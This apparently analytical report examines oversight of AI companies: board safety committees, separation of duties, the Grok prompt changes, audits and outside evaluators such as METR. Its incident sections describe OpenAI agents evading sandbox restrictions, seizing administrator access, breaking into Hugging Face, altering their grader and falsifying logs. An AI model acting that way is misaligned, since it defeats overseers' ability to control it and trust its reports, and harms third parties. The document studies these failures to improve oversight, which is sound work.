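Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to KSL. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan comes from an industry where companies must persuade a regulator that a product is safe before selling it. No published rule lets the committee halt an ordinary release, and there is no public testimony like Kolter's about its work.

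The Long-Term Benefit Trust's only known actions are appointments to the board. When TIME examined the company's documents in May 2024, the trust elected one of five directors and was due to elect two from that July and three from November. It now elects four of seven. Its first choice was Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. These choices give the trust a lasting influence on how the board thinks, but they don't show whether the trust would remove a director who allowed the release of a dangerous model.

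The trust has also lost people who might have pressed the point. Christiano, one of its original five trustees, resigned before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and his seat was still empty in May. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

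After Altman's dismissal, worried investors and customers asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. Dario Amodei later said that the company's checks and balances made it much harder. At the time, shareholders still elected most of the board. Now that the trust elects the majority, directors who owe nothing to investors could vote to dismiss Amodei, just as OpenAI's did with Altman. The dismissal might not last, because Anthropic's employees, like OpenAI's, own shares and could leave. An assurance that the board will not suddenly remove the chief executive comforts investors only because it means a weaker check on him.

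Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups of directors, each serving for three years, once most of its founders have gone and their special voting share has expired. Many investors dislike such boards because poor directors take longer to replace. But the delay would also protect a director who had just refused a profitable release.

### Boards under a controlling founder

Elon Musk could reverse a refusal by SpaceX's board by replacing directors. If five of nine directors voted against a new data centre, for example, he could use his voting power to replace enough of them to win the next vote, without risking his own job. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could replace directors who had dismissed him, and the new ones could then rehire him.

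Directors whom a controlling founder can replace still have some power. Replacing them takes time, and a few weeks may be enough for a safety test to finish or for a supplier to sell its chips to someone else. A director who resigns and explains why can alert regulators, lenders and customers. Independent members of an audit committee can refuse to approve a deal with a company in which the founder has an interest. A controlling founder who valued the directors' advice might even listen to them more readily than an ordinary chief executive would, because he need not fear that an objection is the start of a campaign to remove him.

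But these directors depend on Musk's goodwill or on someone else reacting to the publicity, and they know this before they vote. If Musk will get his way in the end, a director who objects loses her seat and only delays him briefly, so she may prefer to keep the seat and raise milder concerns in private.

### Which condition fails at each board

A working check needs information, authority, independence and time. The table applies these conditions to OpenAI's former board and to the three present arrangements.

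| Board | Information | Authority | Independence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in November 2023 | Poor, by its own account | Complete on paper, but not over staff or computing power | Strong towards investors | Enough to vote, but not to prepare |
| OpenAI's SSC | Good on releases, doubtful on internal tests | Strong, including over models that pass OpenAI's thresholds | Mixed, as most members also serve on the company's board | Part-time members and no known staff |
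| Anthropic's board and its safety committee | Regular briefings, largely from the company | Can dismiss the chief executive, but unclear over ordinary releases | Fairly strong, as the trust elects the majority | Part-time members |
| SpaceX's board | Whatever Musk and his managers provide | Cannot dismiss Musk | Weak, as he elects most directors | Lasts until he replaces them |

SpaceX's board is the weakest of these checks. The person its directors are supposed to check can replace them. This lack of independence undermines everything else, so better information would be of limited use to them. At Anthropic, the weakest condition is authority over releases. The company could fix this by publishing a rule that lets the safety committee stop a release.

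The SSC is weakest in its access to information. Kolter is entitled to everything the company regularly shares with its own board, and to any further safety information the board receives, but not to information that management has given neither board. In June, the people responding to the incident had the important warning but had concluded that the test could continue. A committee that relies on management for its information would have learned of the problem only if someone had already recognised how serious it was.

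Directors who received more information would need more time to review it. The agents involved in the break-in exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Someone who looked at one a minute, for 40 hours a week, would need about 29 weeks to get through them. Five directors who each gave the committee one day a week would together work the hours of one full-time employee.

A check needs all four conditions, so improving the weakest one helps most. Suppose a committee has a 90% chance of meeting each of three conditions and a 20% chance of meeting the fourth. If these chances are independent, it meets all four about 15% of the time. Raising the lowest chance from 20% to 40% doubles that figure, while raising one of the others from 90% to 100% adds less than two percentage points.

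Giving the SSC even more power over releases would therefore achieve little. A small staff of its own would help much more, especially if OpenAI's incident responders had to report directly to that staff when a model escaped its restrictions. The Foundation's board can already insist on the staff, whether or not Altman agrees.

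## Splitting decisions between people

OpenAI's safety committee can refuse a release only if it hears about the danger in time. A company can also use separation of duties, which means arranging routine work so that nobody can finish a risky task alone, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Banks, armies and software companies use it. It works well against clerks and engineers but badly against the person at the top.

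### Who requests, approves, carries out and records

In an ordinary purchase, one person makes the request, another approves it, a third carries it out and a fourth records it. Suppose an engineer asks for $1 million of servers. Her manager approves the order, the purchasing department places it, and an accounts clerk pays only after matching the invoice with the order and with a delivery note from the warehouse. To send the money to a friend's company for servers that did not exist, the engineer would have to fool or recruit someone at the warehouse as well as her manager. Splitting the work also catches honest errors because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, people do not see their own mistakes.

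David Clark and David Wilson brought this practice into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems were mainly designed to stop people from reading secrets, while businesses worried more about authorised employees entering false data. Clark and Wilson proposed that users should change important data only through approved programs, that different people should perform the different steps of a transaction, and that whoever certifies a program should not be allowed to run it. Because two employees could conspire to defeat this arrangement, they suggested choosing the people for each transaction at random. With ten possible approvers, a dishonest employee with one accomplice among them would be assigned that accomplice only a tenth of the time.

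A related idea is to divide a single act between people. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "separation of privilege" among its design principles and credits the observation to Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people or organisations can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it (quoted in Shostack, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*).

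### One man at both desks

Barings, a London bank, collapsed in February 1995 because Nick Leeson, a manager in Singapore, both traded and controlled the record of his trades. He ran the bank's futures trading there and supervised the settlement staff, who confirmed trades with the exchange, paid what the bank owed and reported its positions to London. From 1992 he hid losing trades in an error account numbered 88888. The hidden losses were about £2 million at the end of 1992, £23 million at the end of 1993 and £208 million at the end of 1994. He then bet heavily that Japanese shares would recover from the Kobe earthquake, but they fell further. The losses reached £827 million, more than the bank could cover, and the Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1.

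A settlement manager who did not report to Leeson could have stopped him by adding up what the bank owed the exchange, which took no skill at trading. Barings' own auditors warned in 1994 that Leeson could start a trade and then have it settled and recorded as he wished. They recommended that someone else take over settlement, but he still controlled it when the bank failed.

People outside Leeson's office also had a chance to catch him, but London sent Singapore hundreds of millions of pounds without establishing whose trades the money was for. Barings had plenty of controls, unlike FTX, which had hardly any, but it let Leeson run both trading and settlement, which should have been separate.

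### What a second signature is worth

Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the effect of adding reviewers in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs everyone's approval, with a polyarchy, in which any one approval is enough. If each of two reviewers independently approves a project with probability p, the probability that both approve is p², and the probability that at least one does is

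1 − (1 − p)².

The two reviewers from the comparison of a named decider with a committee each approve an unsafe release with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9. If both must approve, 4% of unsafe releases (0.2²) and 81% of safe ones (0.9²) go through. If either can approve alone, 36% of unsafe releases (1 − 0.8²) and 99% of safe ones (1 − 0.1²) go through.

Requiring the second signature therefore blocks 16 more of every 100 unsafe releases proposed, and 9 more of every 100 safe ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe proposals are and how much harm they do. If one proposal in 20 is unsafe, the second signature is worth requiring when an unsafe release does at least 11 times as much harm as a safe release does good. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon easily meets that threshold, while a small change to a chatbot's tone probably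 does not.

All of this assumes that the second reviewer makes up her own mind. Suppose instead that she copies the first reviewer three times in four and judges for herself only the fourth time. An unsafe release then gets both signatures with probability

0.2 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%.

One reviewer alone would have approved 20%, so the second reviewer removed only 4 percentage points, compared with 16 if she had judged independently. In general, a second reviewer who copies the first with probability d reduces approvals by (1 − d)p(1 − p), where p is the share one reviewer alone would approve. If she copies three quarters of the time, she gives a quarter of the protection of an independent reviewer, but the company pays her the same salary and waits as long for her answer. The paperwork doesn't show the difference, because every release has two signatures either way.

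A company can measure how much its reviewers copy each other. If the first reviewer has approved an unsafe proposal, an independent second reviewer will still refuse it 80% of the time, while one who copies this often will refuse it only 20% of the time. Managers could occasionally submit a deliberately flawed proposal that carries a respected colleague's approval, and count how many reviewers catch the flaw. They could also hide the reviewers' answers from each other until both have answered, which is free and prevents copying.

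### When anyone can act alone

When a company gives many employees the same release permission, any one of them can release something dangerous, though companies rarely choose this deliberately. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. The scientists disagree about whether to publish the discovery, and any one of them can do so.

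If five people can each release something alone, and each wrongly decides to do so with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

A bad outcome doesn't require any of the five to be reckless. Each makes the right choice four times in five, but the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic that day. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by following a majority vote, even when they feel sure of their own judgement. The table compares the possible rules, using the same error rates as before.

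| Who must approve | Unsafe releases that go ahead | Safe releases that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Either of two | 36% | 99% |
| Both of two | 4% | 81% |
| Both of two, when the second usually copies | 16% | 88% |
| Any one of five | 67% | Almost 100% |
| At least three of five | 6% | 99% |
| All five | Almost 0% | 59% |

Requiring a majority of five people stops nearly as many unsafe releases as requiring two signatures, and blocks hardly any safe ones. But it needs five competent people who think independently, and five executives who read the same summary and report to the same chief executive may provide little more independent judgment than one. The principle of conformity also leads to the wrong decision when the only person who wants to act is right.

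The curse also applies between companies. If five companies each have a dangerous model and one publishes its weights, good controls at the other four don't prevent the release. Inside a company, the risk likewise rises with the number of people who hold a permission. Suppose 50 engineers can each change a chatbot's instructions without a second approval, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of making a seriously bad change in a given month. The chance of at least one such change within a year is about 45%.

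### Weights, code and tests

Stolen model weights cannot be recalled, so it is natural to require two people's approval for access to them. OpenAI lists multi-party approval among its protections for the weights of unreleased models, along with encryption, continuous monitoring and detailed logs. It does not specify in its framework how many people must approve or who can change the list of approvers.

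Such a rule can be enforced mathematically by dividing a secret key among several people, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one other point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to find the line, and therefore the key. A single point is consistent with every possible height, so one person learns nothing about the key. Curves of higher degree can require three or more people.

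Software companies usually separate duties through code review, in which a colleague reads an engineer's change before it takes effect. A company can leave this to custom, or it can configure its systems to reject any change that a second person hasn't approved. Most companies also keep a way to bypass this block in emergencies, so the strength of the block depends on who can use the bypass and who finds out when it is used.

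The people who build a model know most about how to test it, but they also want it to pass. NASA has a separate team check software whose failure could kill astronauts. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, that team has its own managers and budget, on the view that technical independence alone is not enough. OpenAI's testers lack that protection because the chief executive controls their budget.

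AI agents can undo a separation of duties that looks sound on an organisation chart. If one copy of a model writes a change and another reviews it, the reviewer is likely to miss the same errors. Agents may also have access to the records of their own work. In the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the system monitoring an agent should write the log, rather than the agent itself, for the same reason that a trader should not settle his own trades.

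### The changes to Grok's instructions

The clearest public failure of separation of duties at an AI company involved a few lines of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company attaches to every conversation with its chatbot. A July 2025 article in Fortune explained that changing the system prompt alters the chatbot's behaviour quickly and without retraining the model. An engineer can therefore take just a few minutes to change what millions of people read.

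In February 2025 users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, found an instruction in its prompt to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a senior engineer at the company, blamed an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI. According to VentureBeat, he wished the employee had "asked for confirmation before pushing the change", and eWeek reported that he admitted code reviewers had missed it. Babuschkin told users that Musk had not been involved. Fortune (2025) reported that he also said the system was working as it should, because xAI had left the prompt open to inspection and removed the line when people complained.

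He had a point about openness, since outsiders caught an instruction that insiders had let through, but they caught it only after it had taken effect. If reviewers did look at the change, they either failed to read a conspicuous line that protected the company's owner from criticism or saw nothing wrong with it. In either case, their approval would be little different from the copying reviewer's.

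A more serious change followed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when someone altered the prompt so that Grok would give a particular answer on a political subject. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated matters, such as business software. xAI said the change was unauthorised and violated its policies, and that the person responsible had "circumvented" its existing code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not name the person or explain how they had got around the review.

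xAI made three promises, which VentureBeat printed in full. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could examine every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would have a team watching Grok's answers around the clock, to respond faster when other measures failed.

xAI kept the first promise immediately. Newsday found the instructions on GitHub the same day. The second promise is the one that concerns separation of duties, and outsiders have no way to test it. The wording suggests that until May the review had been a custom that one determined employee could ignore. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, the lock had opened with a single key.

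Within two months Grok failed again, and this time nobody appears to have evaded the review. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the July 4 weekend xAI's published prompt told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided they were well supported. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI attributed the behaviour to a separate July 7 update to code that fed into the chatbot, which had reactivated old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

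If xAI's explanation is right, the instructions reached the model through code that its new checks didn't cover. A company that reviews only the prompt file will miss anything that other code adds to what the model reads. The 16-hour delay also suggests that the monitoring team was either slow or needed someone else's permission to act.

A reviewer cannot block behaviour that arises without anyone proposing a change. Later that month xAI acknowledged that Grok 4, when asked for its own opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and adopted that view. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison (2025), the model inferred that it should do this from knowing who had made it, so no employee needed to add an instruction. xAI edited the prompt to discourage this behaviour and published the edit, which shows that the May promise of openness still had some effect.

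The larger changes to Grok's politics seem to have had the company's approval. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the newspaper compared versions of Grok on 41 political questions and found that xAI had repeatedly altered the public version to favour conservative positions, often after Musk complained about an answer. By July 11, The Decoder reported, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, although they still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. Musk had openly promised some of these changes, and a private owner is entitled to decide what his product is like. Code review lets other people at xAI catch an engineer's bad edit, but it gives them no power over an edit that Musk wants.

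Former xAI employees have since described the same limit in matters of safety. The Decoder reported in 2026 that two of them told The Verge, a technology news site, that xAI lacked safety standards, and that one said Musk had pushed to make Grok less restricted because he saw safety measures as censorship. Devin Kim, an engineer, is suing xAI, claiming it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026).

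In December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk and xAI over sexual images that Grok allegedly made of real people, including children. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026), the state claims that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned about the problem and that the company's leaders dismissed or ignored them. Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) notes that Musk had said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. No court has ruled on Kim's claims or the state's. If they are true, many people at xAI saw the danger, but the company could release a product without their approval.

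### Why the control fails at the top

Management override happens when a senior person bypasses a control that binds everyone else. They might use an administrator's account to approve their own request, tell a subordinate to sign, or change the rule first and then comply with it. Only the first leaves an obvious trace, because in the other two cases the record shows that everyone followed the procedure.

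Saltzer and Schroeder describe hierarchical control, in which one authorisation controls who can change another, so that the permissions form a tree. An engineer cannot add herself to the list of people who may change a prompt, but her manager can add her, and a director can change the list of managers. The person at the top has nobody above them who can refuse, and at xAI that person is Musk. Leeson was at the top only in Singapore, and Barings' London office could have taken control of settlement away from him in an afternoon.

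Nuclear weapons show the same pattern, even with strict two-person rules. The two officers in an American missile crew must turn their keys at the same moment, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. This protects against a crew member who is mad, bribed or mistaken, but not against a president who is, because the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The officers who receive the order check that it came from the president. They may refuse an illegal order, but they would have only minutes to decide and would know little about the reasons for it. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

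Speed is a serious reason to let the president order a nuclear strike alone. A missile from Russia could arrive in about half an hour, and a president who had to find and persuade a second official might be unable to respond in time. Sole authority also keeps the decision away from generals. But the need for speed applies only when an attack is under way. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in *The President and the Bomb* (2018) that for any order to use nuclear weapons first, the defence secretary should also have to certify that it was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. The president could still respond alone to an attack.

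A company deciding whether to release an AI model has much more time than a leader deciding how to respond to a nuclear attack. The company may lose customers if a rival launches a model, but it won't be destroyed within half an hour. The need to decide quickly is the best reason for giving one person sole authority over nuclear weapons, but it is a poor reason for giving a chief executive sole authority over releases.

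Some institutions have required a second person's approval even for their top leader's decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Sweden's constitution of 1809 made the king's decisions void unless a minister also signed them, and the minister had to answer for them. The rule depended on someone outside the king's control who could hold the minister to account. An AI company's equivalent would be an approver whom the chief executive can neither appoint nor dismiss. The committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board comes fairly close to this.

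A company that will not require a second person's approval can at least make overrides visible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each AI company to publish a map of who holds each important power, who can override them and which body must be told. They also want each company to keep a record of every override, with a name and a reason. These measures would not have stopped Musk from changing Grok's politics, but they would have given an engineer ordered to skip a review a place to record who gave the order.

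### What the delay costs

Waiting for a second reviewer costs the same whether or not she thinks for herself. Suppose the wait costs $20 million per release and one release in 50 is unsafe. On the earlier figures, an independent reviewer prevents an unsafe release in 0.32% of cases. Ignoring the safe releases she blocks, the wait is worthwhile if an unsafe release would do more than about $6 billion of damage. For a reviewer who copies the first one three times in four, the threshold rises to $25 billion. The disasters in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework start at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so either reviewer would be worth the wait if those were the harms at stake. For smaller dangers, a company that finds reviews too slow may do better to make them more independent than to abolish them.

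Having reviewers work at the same time can reduce the delay. If two reviewers each need three days, they finish in three days instead of six, and neither can copy the other's answer. Spare key holders also help. If each is reachable at night with probability 0.8, a rule that requires two particular people fails 36% of the time, while a rule that accepts any two of five fails less than 1% of the time. However, the second rule gives a conspirator ten possible pairs to work with instead of one.

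Stopping something should usually need fewer people than starting it. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord to halt the line, and nobody may punish them for it. During Grok's 16 hours of failure in July 2025, requiring two people to agree to switch it off could only have made things worse. But single vetoes carry a version of the unilateralist's curse. If each of 100 employees has a one in 1,000 chance per month of stopping a service by mistake, customers will lose it in about one month out of ten. A company could let any one of them stop it for a few hours and require a second person to extend the stop.

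## Audit and outside inspection

An auditor looks for evidence of what happened after the fact, whereas a reviewer who approves a release judges it in advance, usually from a description of the company's plans. The auditor might check whether the second signature came before the launch, or whether the monitoring software was switched on. She then reports to someone other than the people she examined. An audit comes too late to stop the decision it covers, but people who expect one have a reason to follow the procedure, and directors can act on the findings before the next decision. Managers can fail to act on them, though, as managers at Barings did after the 1994 warning about Nick Leeson.

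An auditor can detect skipped reviews without checking every change. If 2% of the changes to a company's models skipped the required review, an auditor who checks 100 changes at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one of them. This works only if the auditor controls the selection, because engineers could choose 100 changes with perfect paperwork.

### Internal audit

Banks and other large companies often organise their checks using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The first line is the managers who run the business and take its risks, which at an AI company means the teams that train models and launch products. The second line is specialists in risk, security and compliance, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal auditors, who test whether everyone else's controls work and report to the board. The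 board should have the final say over hiring and dismissing the chief auditor.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors more accurate information than management does, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He conceded that auditors cost money and slow research down, that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits, and that a team unable or unwilling to find problems is of no use.

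Internal auditors are well placed to find the kinds of failure that have occurred recently, and checking that a safeguard is switched on takes much less scientific talent than inventing one. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its automated filters against known chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An auditor who regularly sent test requests through the filters might have found the gap within weeks. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI was not running the monitors that read agents' reasoning on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods would have prevented that incident, and that companies need organisational changes to ensure they adopt them.

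### What twelve companies have promised

AI developers' published safety policies give internal auditors very little to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) graded the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, it includes the policy passage the score was based on, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

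Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest at 50%. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

Governance was the area where companies could most easily improve by copying one another. A company that matched the best existing policy on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, while the median score was 20%. The gap was much smaller for risk analysis, where even the best policies were weak. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas nobody yet knows how to do some of the risk analysis.

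The graders assessed companies' published policies, not their behaviour. Large listed companies generally have internal auditors for their accounts, so a zero for internal audit may mean only that the policy gives those auditors no part in AI safety. The grades for oversight by directors and their risk committees may also miss powers that the policies leave out. For example, OpenAI's framework does not mention that the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. But outsiders can't hold a company to a promise that it leaves out of its published policy. The choice of criteria also involved judgement, and Siméon Campos, one of the graders, had led the work behind the benchmark.

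### Evidence from fraud

There is too little data on AI companies to test whether audits reduce harm. The closest large body of evidence is on employees who steal from their employers. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a survey published every two years by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 1,921 such cases. Owners and executives committed 19% of the frauds, with a median loss of $500,000, compared with $184,000 for managers and $60,000 for other employees. In about a fifth of cases, investigators identified the override of existing controls as the main weakness that allowed the fraud.

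Companies that used surprise audits, hotlines or automated searches of their data had median fraud losses at least 50% lower than companies that did not. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the frauds, internal audits 14% and external audits 3%. This supports Schuett's idea of having internal auditors receive whistleblowers' reports, since an auditor with a tip knows where to look.

These are correlations, and the controls may not have caused the whole difference. Companies that pay for surprise audits are probably better run in other ways. Executives may also cause larger losses because they have access to more money, whether or not they override any controls.

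Better detection can make the median loss look lower at audited companies even if audits prevent no losses. Suppose two identical companies each suffer frauds of $20,000, $200,000 and $1 million. One has regular audits and finds all three, so its median loss is $200,000. The other notices only the two larger frauds, so its median is $600,000. The audits appear to have cut losses by two thirds, although both companies lost the same amount.

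Fraud also differs from a bad release because the thief knows he is doing wrong and tries to hide it. Executives who release a dangerous model may believe it is safe, and the record of their decision may be complete and honest. An auditor would then have to judge the quality of their evidence, which is harder than finding a false invoice.

### How OpenAI learned what its agents were doing

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 followed two months of warning signs. The agents involved had access to Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages and was supposed to keep them off the internet. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

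| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, which became a message board | Nothing, as far as is known |
| Around May 26 | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | A team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained an administrator's powers over Artifactory | An alert led responders to the message board, but they let the test continue |
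| July 4–7 | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | Responders found the takeover, closed the known routes and restarted the tests |
| July 8–13 | Built a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | No alert that led to action |
| July 19–20 | The attack on Hugging Face had ended | Staff found suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems and traced the break-in to its agents |

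A team at OpenAI had therefore seen part of the problem nearly eight weeks before the company understood it. Each time, staff treated what they found as a separate technical fault. When they repaired Artifactory in early July, the leaders in charge of incidents did not realise what it meant that the agents were communicating. The repair removed the agents' method but did not stop them from looking for another, and they found one within days.

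OpenAI discovered partly by accident that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that autonomous agents had attacked it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI got in touch about the announcement without realising that its own agents were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

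Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel, mention a July audit. This seems to have been the investigation after the break-in, because OpenAI's account describes staff reacting to alerts and outages. A scheduled audit in June would have had a better chance of preventing the attack. An auditor who heard about the message board could have asked how many agents were using it and whether any other test ran on the same system.

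OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a quicker response. That is easier to see in hindsight, since researchers who train agents probably see a lot of odd behaviour that leads nowhere. Employees had also warned executives about weak monitoring months earlier, and an auditor with direct access to the board could have connected those warnings with the incidents.

### METR's investigation

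OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

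They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had succeeded in falsifying their own logs on a small scale. In any audit of AI agents, the agents may have tampered with the evidence.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13 and left out the training incidents in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents behaved but not why OpenAI took so long to notice. They first had two days on site, and OpenAI let them return twice when they said their data were incomplete, which a company trying to hide something would probably not have done.

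The transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data, and expected that they had missed other mistakes. They also could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Having to rely on the company's own model makes an outside team less independent.

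Outside auditors also have a reason to be polite when the company decides whether to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

METR has since called for investigations to trace such behaviour to the training that caused it and test whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

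### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic writes reports on the risks its models pose and has had METR review several of them. It gave METR drafts with and without redactions for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 for a review in March 2026. In a review published in May 2026, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public document. METR's criticism seems to have improved Anthropic's argument, although Opus 4.6 had been in use for months by then.

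The most important review so far is METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 20, 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that this claim was correct. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarised the review as questioning the method but affirming the conclusion.

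METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That judgement will be out of date when the next model is more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

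METR got even deeper access for its August 12 to October 29 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, according to the same piece.

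Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions freely but removed much of the evidence behind them, which it said could help competitors. METR could list what was missing. Its summary, republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Readers who don't want to trust a chief executive have to trust METR instead. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a launch, but few people can check whether its conclusions are right.

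### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator with this access could read internal messages, follow up on rumours and choose whom to question, and so would depend much less on what managers decided to show.

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table is based on descriptions of the agreements' terms in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

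| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run to date based on trial and reward | One training run, with a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
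| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour | Six weeks, and no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

This is valuable work by serious organisations, but it isn't what Altman promised. Mowshowitz notes that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and that none of them has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety rules, which is an auditor's central task. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that he had watched outsiders negotiate over small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

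Apollo's terms let OpenAI remove confidential information from the two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

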